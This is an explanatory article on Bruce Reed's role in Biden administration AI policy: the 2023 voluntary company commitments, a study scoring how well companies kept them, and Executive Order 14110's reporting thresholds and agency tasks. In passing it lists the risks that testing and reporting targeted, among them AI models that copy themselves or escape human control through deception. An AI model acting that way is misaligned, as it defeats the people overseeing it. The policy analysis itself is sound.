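# Bruce Reed and the Biden administration's AI policy: the 2023 company commitments and Executive Order 14110

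## Who Bruce Reed is and why he thought AI was urgent

Bruce Reed (born 1960) is an American political adviser who led the Biden White House's work on artificial intelligence. He was President Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy from January 2021 to January 2025. That work led to the voluntary commitments, which are promises on safety, security and trust that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023. It also led to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Reed grew up in Idaho, studied English at Princeton and Oxford, and wrote speeches for Senator Al Gore. He became President Bill Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and was Vice President Biden's chief of staff from 2011 to 2013. Since March 2025 he has led the AI work of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for telling parents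 which films and games suit which ages.

A deputy chief of staff works for the president alone and does not need Senate confirmation. The office has no power of its own to issue regulations or give orders to companies. Its influence comes from closeness to the president, which lets the deputy bring cabinet departments and executives together, settle disputes between agencies, and shape what reaches the president's desk. Reed oversaw policy development and the State of the Union address, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025). He has openly acknowledged that the AI work had little legal force behind it. When Silicon Valley investors accused the administration of overreaching, he replied that it lacked the regulatory authority to overreach "even if we wanted to", in a Mashable interview that also appears as Creative Collaboration's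 *Kids and AI* (2025).

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can apply to private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and a later president can withdraw it. The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* defines generative AI as the branch of AI that can create new images, audio, video and text. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it passes for real. Voice cloning means using AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm.

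### Privacy law and the quarrel over Section 230

In Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, Reed said that he was no tech expert and that he became interested in technology policy as a parent, when his children encountered the iPhone and social media and he and his wife had to work out when to say no. He advised Common Sense Media from 2015 to 2020, and in that role he helped negotiate the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which gives Californians the right to learn which companies receive information about them and to have that information deleted.

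Joseph Menn of Reuters described the bargaining in *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020), which ran in Insurance Journal. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had organized a ballot initiative on privacy, and the technology companies opposed it. Reed drafted language that Apple could accept, and Apple dropped its opposition. The initiative then looked like a serious threat, so the other companies agreed to talk. Bob Hertzberg, majority leader of the state senate, then drafted a last-minute bill that kept most of the initiative but gave the large companies a chance to soften it in later years.

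Hertzberg told Menn that Reed was the core of the group behind the bill and that the initiative "would not have happened without Bruce". Mactaggart said Reed wanted to get something done and was not an ideologue. Both men were his allies, so their praise should be discounted somewhat, but the part about Apple is specific and fits the rest of the story. Reed has since called the act the first privacy law in the United States, which is an overstatement. Congress had legislated on medical records and children's data in the 1990s, and Common Sense Media makes the narrower claim that the act was the country's first comprehensive consumer privacy law. The act still had national reach, because so many technology companies have their headquarters in California and Congress passed no federal equivalent. The companies negotiated in 2018 because voters might have imposed something stricter if they had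 refused.

Two years later Reed took a much harder line. In a chapter for the anthology *Which Side of History?*, he and James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, attacked Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. According to Wyrich's *Biden's deputy chief of staff pick wants Section 230 repealed*, the news site Protocol ran the chapter as an opinion piece in December 2020.

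Reed and Steyer began with the law's history. In the 1990s a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be held liable like a newspaper publisher because it had set standards for what users could post. A company that tried to keep its service clean ran a bigger legal risk than one that never tried. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that added risk. Reed and Steyer contended that later court rulings stretched a protection for companies that moderate into one for companies that barely do, which saved platforms billions of dollars and harmed children and democratic politics. They pointed to the massacre of 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which was broadcast live on Facebook, possibly without the company breaking any law.

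Reed and Steyer offered Congress several options for Section 230. It could keep adding exceptions, as it did in 2018 when it removed immunity from sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking; revenge porn might be next. It could reserve immunity for platforms that make reasonable efforts to moderate, as the law professor Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution proposed. But Reed and Steyer thought Washington "would be better off throwing out Section 230 and starting over", on the principle that the polluter pays. Platforms would be responsible for any content that earned them money. A platform that sold advertising next to harmful material would be complicit in the harm, and one whose algorithms promoted such material would have to help put things right. "The only real way to moderate content is to moderate the business model," they wrote. At the book's online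 launch, Reed compared the big platforms with newspaper publishers and broadcasters, according to ITPro's *Biden team signals president-elect may target Section 230 and data privacy*.

Defenders of Section 230 attacked the comparison with publishers, which is the weakest part of the case. A newspaper's editors read everything before it goes to print, which no platform can do. *Toward Textual Internet Immunity* (2021), a legal article, describes the volume of posts as inconceivable and therefore calls the duty of review that platforms would face without Section 230 "economically crippling". Techdirt's *Biden's Top Tech Advisor Trots Out Dangerous Ideas For 'Reforming' Section 230*, a point-by-point reply to the essay, argues that a company facing that liability would delete anything doubtful, including a great deal of lawful speech. It adds that only the richest companies could pay for the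 reviewers, so a measure aimed at Facebook would end up shielding Facebook from competitors. After the 2018 exception, Craigslist closed its dating section and Facebook launched a dating service of its own. The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* still makes the underlying point in 2026 that the immunity lets a company take down some posts without becoming liable for all the rest.

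Another problem is that repeal would take away an immunity without creating an offense. Much of what Reed and Steyer deplored, such as hate speech and conspiracy videos, is lawful in the United States, and the legal scholars Jeff Kosseff and Daphne Keller have argued that the First Amendment also protects a platform's amplification of it. Tech Policy Press' *Section 230 Reform Naysayers Ignore Clear Problems Online and the Clear Solutions* counters that an amendment along Citron's lines would be constitutional. Even if so, the amendment, the most defensible of Reed's remedies, would do least about Facebook, the company he and Steyer were angriest with. Techdirt observes that Facebook, with its tens of thousands of moderators, would easily pass a test of reasonable efforts. The sites that might fail include Omegle, 4chan and 8chan, which Common Sense Media's *The Internet's "Safe Harbor" Is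 Not Safe for Kids* (2019) had singled out as places where predators and harassers find victims.

Biden had himself called for revoking Section 230 in early 2020. The law outlasted his presidency.

### The case for moving fast

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reed told Sidecar that a few people in the administration, mostly on the national security side, had already been worrying about AI. He said most of his colleagues, like most of the industry, did not expect it so soon.

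Reed's main argument for acting quickly on AI came from social media. In the 2025 Mashable interview, he said social media companies had rushed ahead, ignored children's privacy and safety, and left the country with "a youth mental health crisis". He argued that there was limited time to put safeguards on AI before business practices became entrenched and difficult to regulate. Biden held a similar view while in office. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press article, that he thought the government had been late to deal with social media and that young people were living with the results.

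Reed's claim about timing is more secure than his claim about harm. Researchers disagree about whether social media caused the rise in mental illness among the young, as Creative Collaboration notes after quoting Reed, but the claim about timing does not depend on the answer. Section 230 is a fair example of the timing problem. Congress wrote the rule before the large social networks existed, an industry developed around it, and by 2020 even people who disliked the result could not agree on a change that would do more good than harm. But Section 230 was itself an early rule, so the example cannot settle whether an early rule for AI would be a good one.

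Reed also thought AI was urgent because it could erode trust. He told Sidecar that deepfakes scared Biden, who saw at once what they could do in politics, where truth is already fragile. Reed said that governments and societies depend on trust, and that everything gets harder when people lose it. If families need a secret word to be sure who is on the telephone, he said, that changes how people deal with one another.

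Fraud was the most concrete of the worries. Boak and O'Brien write that Biden wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who sound like someone they love. They also write that the prospect of false images and sounds led him to give priority to labeling and watermarking AI output so that people or software can recognize it. Watermarking only partly addresses the threat, because it helps when the maker of the tool cooperates and someone checks for the mark, and an older person on a phone call can't check. After a White House discussion of voice cloning, apparently in January 2024, a researcher who works with the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid wrote in *White House visit* that automated detectors do well in the laboratory but are "brittle" outside it, and that listeners can no longer rely on breaths and pauses to spot a fake.

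Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had said to him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and that they had to go as fast as the technology or faster. Reed had to turn that instruction into policy.

### Biden's alarm, as Reed described it

Reed's best-known remarks on AI from these years are also about Biden. In the Associated Press interview, Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had seen AI write bad poetry. He had also heard voice cloning, which Reed said could turn three seconds of a person's speech into an entire fake conversation. Reed called that technology "incredible and terrifying", which is about as close as the published interview comes to his personal view.

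Boak and O'Brien's reporting also suggests that the president was engaged. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet discussed it at two others. In June 2023, he met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel ballroom and told them to take as long as they needed. An Oval Office meeting to finish the order, held the same week as a mass shooting in Maine, was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Biden also heard about AI's potential benefits. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked to him about what AI might explain about the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods now that climate change has made past records less reliable. These accounts come from inside a White House that wanted its order to look carefully considered, but the meetings themselves are plausible.

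The same interview was the source of the story that a Tom Cruise film had moved the president to act. One weekend at Camp David, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that even if Biden had no fears about AI before the film, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in it. Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the film had helped inspire the order.

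The dates make that doubtful. Hagy and Jones themselves say that the film premiered on 12 July, that nobody has said exactly when Biden saw it, and that the order was months in the making. The San Francisco meeting took place in June, before the premiere. Reed said only that Biden, who was already worried, came away from the film with more to worry about.

### What Reed himself feared most

The Sidecar interview is the best source for how Reed himself ranks the dangers of AI. The published transcript is machine-generated and undated, but the conversation is very unlikely to have taken place before autumn 2025, because Reed mentions that OpenAI had just released a version of Sora, its video generator, and that California had just passed a law on social media warning labels. The episode came out later. Sidecar lists it as number 119, two after an episode on the January 2026 CES trade show.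 Reed had therefore been out of government for some months when he gave these views, and they may not match what he thought in 2023.

Reed listed biological and chemical weapons, an engineered pandemic and cyberattacks among the "theoretical downsides" that a person could lose sleep over if so inclined. He said AI would speed up both attack and defense, and that the United States needed to stay ahead because the leader sets the rules. That is a calmer tone than one might expect from someone who had overseen an order requiring leading developers to share safety test results with the government. The tone has also dated, and by May 2026 Reed himself was writing in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) that even the Trump administration had revived advance review of the most advanced models, after Anthropic released one called Claude Mythos.

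In the near term he was more worried about people falling into familiar bad habits. He said the worst effects of AI so far came from its power to supercharge social media, because it is good at finding and exploiting people's weaknesses. He was thinking of TikTok, and of frustrated adults as well as children. His related concern about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or confidants, became the center of his later work.

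Reed called the country "woefully unprepared" for AI's effect on jobs. He granted that technology had usually created more opportunities than it destroyed, but he thought this time the losers would be different: lawyers, programmers and others who had spent years and a lot of money learning a profession. He expected AI to make them so much more productive that society would need fewer of them, and their credentials might become meaningless. He thought lost incomes could in theory be replaced, though he expected the rich to resist sharing, and that a lost sense of purpose would be harder to replace. He recalled people who go on disability benefits, cannot find a way back into work and turn to drugs or alcohol, and he feared something similar on a larger scale. He suggested national service and more work in caring for others, where he hoped the human touch would keep its value. He did not estimate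 how many jobs would be lost or when, and his argument is incomplete without such an estimate, because a slow loss would leave time for the kind of adjustment he thinks has worked before.

Asked what people should prepare for, he said he still worried most about people losing faith, whether in an employer, in government or in the way things are going. He thought Sora might finally bring deepfakes to everyone's attention. But he also cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a century's worth of progress on cures within a decade, and said that this alone could make AI worth the trouble.

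He also admitted that AI scams, one of the reasons for urgency, were clearly happening but not on the scale he had anticipated. This surprised him because they seemed so easy to carry out. He said elderly relatives of his had received AI scam calls, and joked that they were too hard of hearing to fall for them.

Reed's impression is evidence that the flood of fraud he feared had not visibly arrived by late 2025, but it does not show how much AI-enabled fraud there was. He gave no figure for what he had expected or for what had happened. Total fraud losses would not answer the question either, because they combine voice cloning with every older kind of deception. Answering it would take a count of the cases in which the criminal used AI, which would be hard to get from victims. Amith Nagarajan, one of the podcast's hosts, told Reed about an employee who drove to an Apple store and nearly bought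 gift certificates at what seemed to be the chief executive's request. Nagarajan did not say whether AI was involved, and the employee may not have known. The researcher in *White House visit* had written of "large scale consumer fraud" well before Reed spoke, also without giving a number.

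## The July 2023 voluntary commitments from AI companies

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. Biden dropped by to tell them they had a fundamental responsibility to make sure their products were safe before release, according to a readout published that day (White House, 2023). Tom's Hardware reported that Sundar Pichai attended for Google, Satya Nadella for Microsoft, Sam Altman for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. They discussed how open companies should be about their AI systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety, and how to protect them from attackers. The July commitments covered all three topics.

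Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the same list of promises. He drew a comparison with social media that Reed also favors, saying it had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do", as Claims Journal (2023) reported. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, after it launched its own AI product.

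Reed's role is documented only in outline. Common Sense Media, announcing his appointment in 2025, credited him with leading the government-wide effort that produced the commitments. That is his employer's description, though it fits the job he held. MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility* reports that his colleagues Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Arati Prabhakar, the head of the White House science office, attended the May meeting. The Sociable adds Zients and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Zients and Raimondo also hosted the September signatories, according to the White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Attendance does not show who negotiated the text, and the announcement does not name the White House negotiators, though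 it lists 20 foreign governments that the administration consulted.

### What the companies promised

The three-page document lists eight commitments and sets no deadlines or penalties. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces it in full. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

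A clause on scope limits much of the list. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover the chatbots people were already using in July 2023. It was also unclear whether the frontier would stay fixed or move with each new release. If it moved, a company slightly behind its best competitor might never have a model in scope. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House changed the clause for the September signatories to cover new models more powerful than the company's own best one. This was a sensible change, since some of those companies were unlikely ever to build the most powerful model in the world.

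**Safety.** The companies promised to red-team major new models before releasing them, using their own staff and outside experts. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as discrimination. Outsiders can look for a published account of the tests but can't easily tell how thorough they were. The text sets no minimum amount of testing and names no result that would require a company to hold a model back.

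The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. The firm commitment is to establish or join a forum on safety standards. Anyone can check whether a company is a member, but members' exchanges are usually confidential, and the text provides only that the forum "can" help them share information about threats.

**Security.** Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies agreed to limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, store the weights securely, and run a program to detect insiders who might steal them. Each company agreed to protect these weights as well as it protects its most valuable trade secrets, so the requirement is weaker for a company that protects its secrets poorly. The commitment doesn't stop a company from deliberately publishing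 its weights. Outsiders have very little evidence for judging compliance, because a company that described its defenses in detail would weaken them.

The other security promise, to reward people who report flaws in the companies' AI systems, is much easier to check. Companies could offer new bounties or prizes or add AI to an existing bug bounty program, and the program's rules would show whether AI is covered. The commitments don't specify the size of the rewards or how quickly a company must repair a flaw.

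**Trust.** The commitment closest to Reed's and Biden's worry about deepfakes was to develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, along with tools to detect whether a company's own system made something. Outsiders can test this by generating a picture and looking for the mark. The commitment does not cover text. It applies only to systems introduced after a company has finished developing its watermark, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

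Companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses and safety test results. This is the only commitment that an outsider can check by reading what the companies publish. But each company could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible. The preamble was stronger, describing a duty to make the results of risk assessments public.

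The last two commitments are barely testable, because almost any large company could point to something it had done under each. In one, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. In the other, they agree to support AI research on problems like cancer and climate change, support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

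### Why the companies signed

Reed told Sidecar that the leading companies were eager to make the commitments because they needed customers to trust their products as the business was starting. He gave much the same account in a May 2026 interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, saying that the executives recognized how fragile their enterprise was and thought it made sense to test products before selling them and to share the results.

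He also gave a legal reason. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, and Reed said the companies "can't conspire together to set practices". The White House was therefore, in his words, "the table they could gather around" to talk honestly about what worried them. The companies' own request after the May meeting for a second one, on cybersecurity threats, supports his account. The White House held that meeting.

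Reed overstated the restriction when he added that the companies are not allowed to talk to each other. Competitors may lawfully work together on safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association for that purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month as the announcement. Still, a safety standard can be hard to tell from an agreement to hold back products, and a company's lawyers would probably rather defend a promise made to the government than a pact with rivals.

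The companies also had a less flattering motive. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, growing calls for regulation had given them ample incentive to accept something voluntary. Reed had seen this happen before, in 2018, when the threat of a ballot initiative led technology companies to negotiate over California's privacy law. A company can want a reputation for safety and also want to help write the rules before someone else does. Evidence that companies kept burdensome promises even when nobody could see whether they did would help distinguish the two motives.

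### The charge that the promises were toothless

One of the first critics was James Steyer, who had written about Section 230 with Reed and headed Common Sense Media, which Reed had advised and would later rejoin. In the group's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), issued on the day of the announcement, he praised Biden's leadership but said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". In TIME's *When it Comes to AI, Let's Move Fast and Fix Things* (2023), he more bluntly advised Americans to take the companies' "lip service with a grain of salt". He also complained that such pledges focused on future risks and neglected harms that children were already suffering. The text of the commitments supports this complaint, since it mentions protecting children only in a list of general aims.

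Other critics objected that the agreement lacked strong enforcement. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported this warning from experts, and the Associated Press report in Claims Journal noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Some also suspected that the companies had promised only what they were already doing. The law firm WilmerHale, though not criticizing the agreement, noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming.

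David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, raised a different objection before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He recalled that Facebook had voluntarily cut back viral videos in 2018 to make time on its platforms "time well spent". TikTok filled the gap, and Meta ended up defending its market share with much the same kind of video. He called the White House commitments positive steps, but not enough, because a less responsible company will take the business that a responsible one gives up. A shared list of promises could in principle address that problem, since every company gives up the same thing, but only if the important competitors all sign and can see that the others are complying. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral were never among the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments, though both signed a separate set of safety commitments at a summit in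 Seoul in May 2024.

The administration conceded most of this. In the July document, it called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. In September it called them a "bridge to government action". In the Sidecar interview, Reed defended the commitments by saying the administration had only been trying to set a code of best practices. Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, who supported the approach, argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws.

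The argument from speed is strong for July 2023, when the practical alternative was no federal rule at all. It is weaker afterward, because the government asked essentially the same things of Apple in 2024 as it had asked of OpenAI a year earlier, apart from the change in scope. The value of interim commitments also depends on what follows them, and the compulsory reporting that the executive order added in October 2023 covered only a small part of what the companies had promised.

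### Whether the companies kept their word

The most thorough test is the study by Wang and colleagues, which used the document's own wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it had met the indicator by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed in 76 percent of cases, which is respectable given that random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time. But the disagreements also suggest that the wording leaves room for interpretation.

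The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
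|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and marks of origin | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

Some of these figures need correcting. The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks; the eight that do make them averaged about 84 percent. The score for rewarding reports of flaws is too low because the commitment lets a company choose between new bounties and an existing program, but the researchers scored each option separately, so a company that chose one lost half the marks. Eight of the sixteen companies had done at least one, so half had kept the promise as written. The paper is also inconsistent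 about weight security. Its abstract gives 17 percent and eleven companies at zero, but its table of scores differs because it gives Palantir full marks.

A point for information sharing can mean little, since every company met the commitment to join a forum by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. They were also the only companies whose published red-teaming covered every risk on the list.

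Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy" after a year. At about the same time, MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing and public reporting.

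This kind of scoring misses anything a company does but doesn't publish. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to provide any. The gap matters most for weight security, where a company may publish nothing out of either negligence or prudence. The scoring is also a poor measure of quality. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organizations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And because seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only three cover weight security, the overall score favors companies that publish a lot.

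The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The early signatories may have scored well because the White House approached companies that were already doing most of what the commitments asked, and the researchers suspect that those companies' existing practices were a better fit. They recommend that in future each signatory publish a report, six months after making its commitments, on what it has done to meet each one, partly to show which actions it would not have taken otherwise.

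## Executive Order 14110: drafting, contents, execution and criticism

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. The order built on those commitments but also used an existing law to make some companies report to the government. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies.

### The people who drafted it

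The drafting followed months of meetings, and Biden went over the final version with his aides in the Oval Office four days before he signed it. Reed told Sidecar that the work was "quite a scramble" and that "a couple of great people", whom he didn't name, were "really driving the bus".

One was almost certainly Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser. Raimondo chose her in February 2024 to direct the new AI Safety Institute. In the Commerce Department's press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Reed called Kelly "a driving force" behind the order. The release elsewhere credits her more narrowly with the domestic parts of the order, on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. An administration official told TIME that she had been involved from the beginning.

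Ben Buchanan, another White House adviser on AI, is a second plausible drafter of the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how he came from Georgetown University to help craft the administration's AI policies, but does not say that he drafted the order.

Barack Obama also helped. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) reports that he and Biden discussed AI over lunch in June 2023, and that Obama then sounded out company heads, academics and advocacy groups. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* adds that Obama joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. Landers and Barr relied on aides to the two presidents, who had reason to play up the partnership, and they do not trace any particular provision to Obama.

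The origin of the part that binds companies is more disputed. Days before Biden signed the order, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, said that his organization, which does much of its research for the government, had assisted the White House. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. A hostile letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collects these accounts (2024). Cruz added that the order contains all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. The overlap fits either account, since the finished order would look much the same whether the White House had adopted RAND's recommendations or copied its drafts.

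Reed believes the order is the longest executive order in American history. He said cabinet members were so excited about AI that each wanted their own department to do what it could. The range of tasks in the order is consistent with his account. For example, it directs the Department of Veterans Affairs to hold two three-month "AI Tech Sprint" competitions and the Small Business Administration to review the rules of its loan programs. Outside pressure also contributed. Boak and O'Brien report that labor and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing.

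### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose certain requirements on industry for national defense. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models or showing an intent to do so.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added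 safeguards against such uses.

Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not set a standard that models had to pass or give the government power to block a model's release.

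Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so a definition that depends on capabilities is hard to apply in advance. The drafters therefore added interim thresholds based on computing power, to last until Commerce set its own technical conditions:

- A general model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was covered above 10^23 operations.
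- A computing cluster was covered if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, with its machines in a single data center and joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Its owner had to report its location and total power.

A cluster that only just meets the third threshold, 10^20 operations per second, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full speed to train a general model that reaches the first threshold. Real training never reaches full speed, because chips sit idle while data arrives and other chips finish their work. At 40 percent of full speed, the training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes at full speed and 42 minutes at 40 percent.

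A cluster of that size would take roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the drafters were aiming at the next generation of models rather than any then on the market.

A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Biden used his emergency economic powers for this provision instead of the Defense Production Act.

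### What agencies had to do

The order gave NIST 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. Much of the work went to the AI Safety Institute, which the order doesn't mention and which Harris announced in London a few days after the signing. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

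Deepfakes were, by Reed's account, the AI danger that had scared Biden most, but the order's response to them was modest. It gave Commerce 240 days to report on methods of watermarking, labeling and detecting AI-generated content, and another 180 days to turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office (OMB) then had 180 more days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the government's own publications. If every stage took its full allowance, the last would end in June 2025, five months after Biden left office. The order's definition of watermarking covers text, which the companies' commitment on watermarks had left out, but the order did not require any private company to watermark anything.

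The drafters had more leverage over research that the government funded. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to buy the makings of a pathogen. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had to require, as a condition of their grants, that researchers buy from suppliers who follow the framework. A supplier could still ignore the framework but would lose the researchers with these grants as customers.

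The order required a report on AI's effect on the labor market and another on how well federal programs could support people who lose their jobs to it. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers and remind them that the law on paying for hours worked still applies when software monitors staff. On civil rights, the housing department had to explain how fair housing law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI in hiring. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including its use in bail, sentencing and predictive policing.

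These provisions are mostly explanations of existing law or requests for more information. Biden could not command the independent regulators, so in the order he only "encouraged" bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use their powers.

He had much more freedom to direct the government's own use of AI. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights or safety. The safeguards could include testing for discrimination, telling people that an agency is using AI, and letting them appeal to a human. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright. OMB finished the guidance in March 2024, and Brookings' *How has the White House AI executive order delivered on its promises* calls it perhaps the order's most consequential product.

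### The White House AI Council and its record

The order created the White House AI Council to coordinate this work and made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed, its chair. The council's other members were 28 officials named in the order, or their stand-ins, including most of the cabinet and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reed could set up subgroups and invite other agencies, but he could not overrule a cabinet secretary, because the order left every department's legal authority unchanged. The order did set deadlines for agencies' tasks, and he could use council meetings to ask which agencies were late.

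The order also directed Reed's office to convene a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists across the government. Together with the national security adviser, the office oversaw the drafting of a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which the rest of the order largely did not cover. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024.

An official who briefed reporters before the signing said that the order's deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with safety and security tasks due first. That was true of most deadlines, but the order also set a few of 30, 45 or 60 days and gave 540 days, until April 2025, for founding four new AI research institutes.

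Daniel Ho of Stanford pointed out that the government had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*. With Biden's order, the agencies reported success at every stage. Reed convened the council on 29 January 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. Nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The National Science Foundation had opened a pilot program to give researchers computing power and data, with contributions from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners.

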